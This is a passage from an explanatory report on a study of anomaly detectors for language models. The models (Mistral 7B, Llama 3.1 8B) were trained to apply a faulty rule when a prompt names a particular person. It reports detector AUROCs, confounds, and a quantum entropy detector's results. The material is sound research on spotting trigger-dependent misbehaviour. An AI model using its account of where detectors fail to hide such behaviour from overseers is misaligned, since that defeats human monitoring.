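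Detection generally worked best on arithmetic tasks. On the other tasks, average AUROCs for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Detection was poor on sentiment classification and questions about city populations, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule on both. Poor detection on science questions (SciQ) and city hemispheres is less informative, because Llama had not learned to behave differently on those tasks. Detectors generally worked better on Mistral, but no detector worked across all models and tasks.

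Some of the apparent success in an earlier version of the test came from the names. With only "Alice" and "Bob", a detector could succeed by detecting the absence of "Alice". Adding more names made the Mahalanobis distance less accurate or no better for Mistral on every task except modular addition. The population questions had another confound. The correct answer was always "true" for the easy Alice questions and never for the hard ones, so even a correct answer could look anomalous.

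Johnston and colleagues also gave some detectors access to unlabelled test data. The best of these, called quantum entropy, combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along a direction in which the test data vary unusually widely. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. They calculated this separately for questions where the faulty rule and the correct method give the same answer and for questions where their answers differ.

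| Model | Both methods give the same answer | The answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.806 | 0.766 |

A detector of wrong answers should score about 0.5 in the first column, because the faulty rule happens to give the right answer there. The quantum entropy detector does nearly as well there as on the other questions, and slightly better for Llama. It therefore responds to the prompt or how the model processes it, whether or not the answer is wrong. Flagging a correct answer reached by a bad rule is useful to a supervisor looking for faulty reasoning, but it is a false alarm for an operator who only wants to withhold wrong answers.
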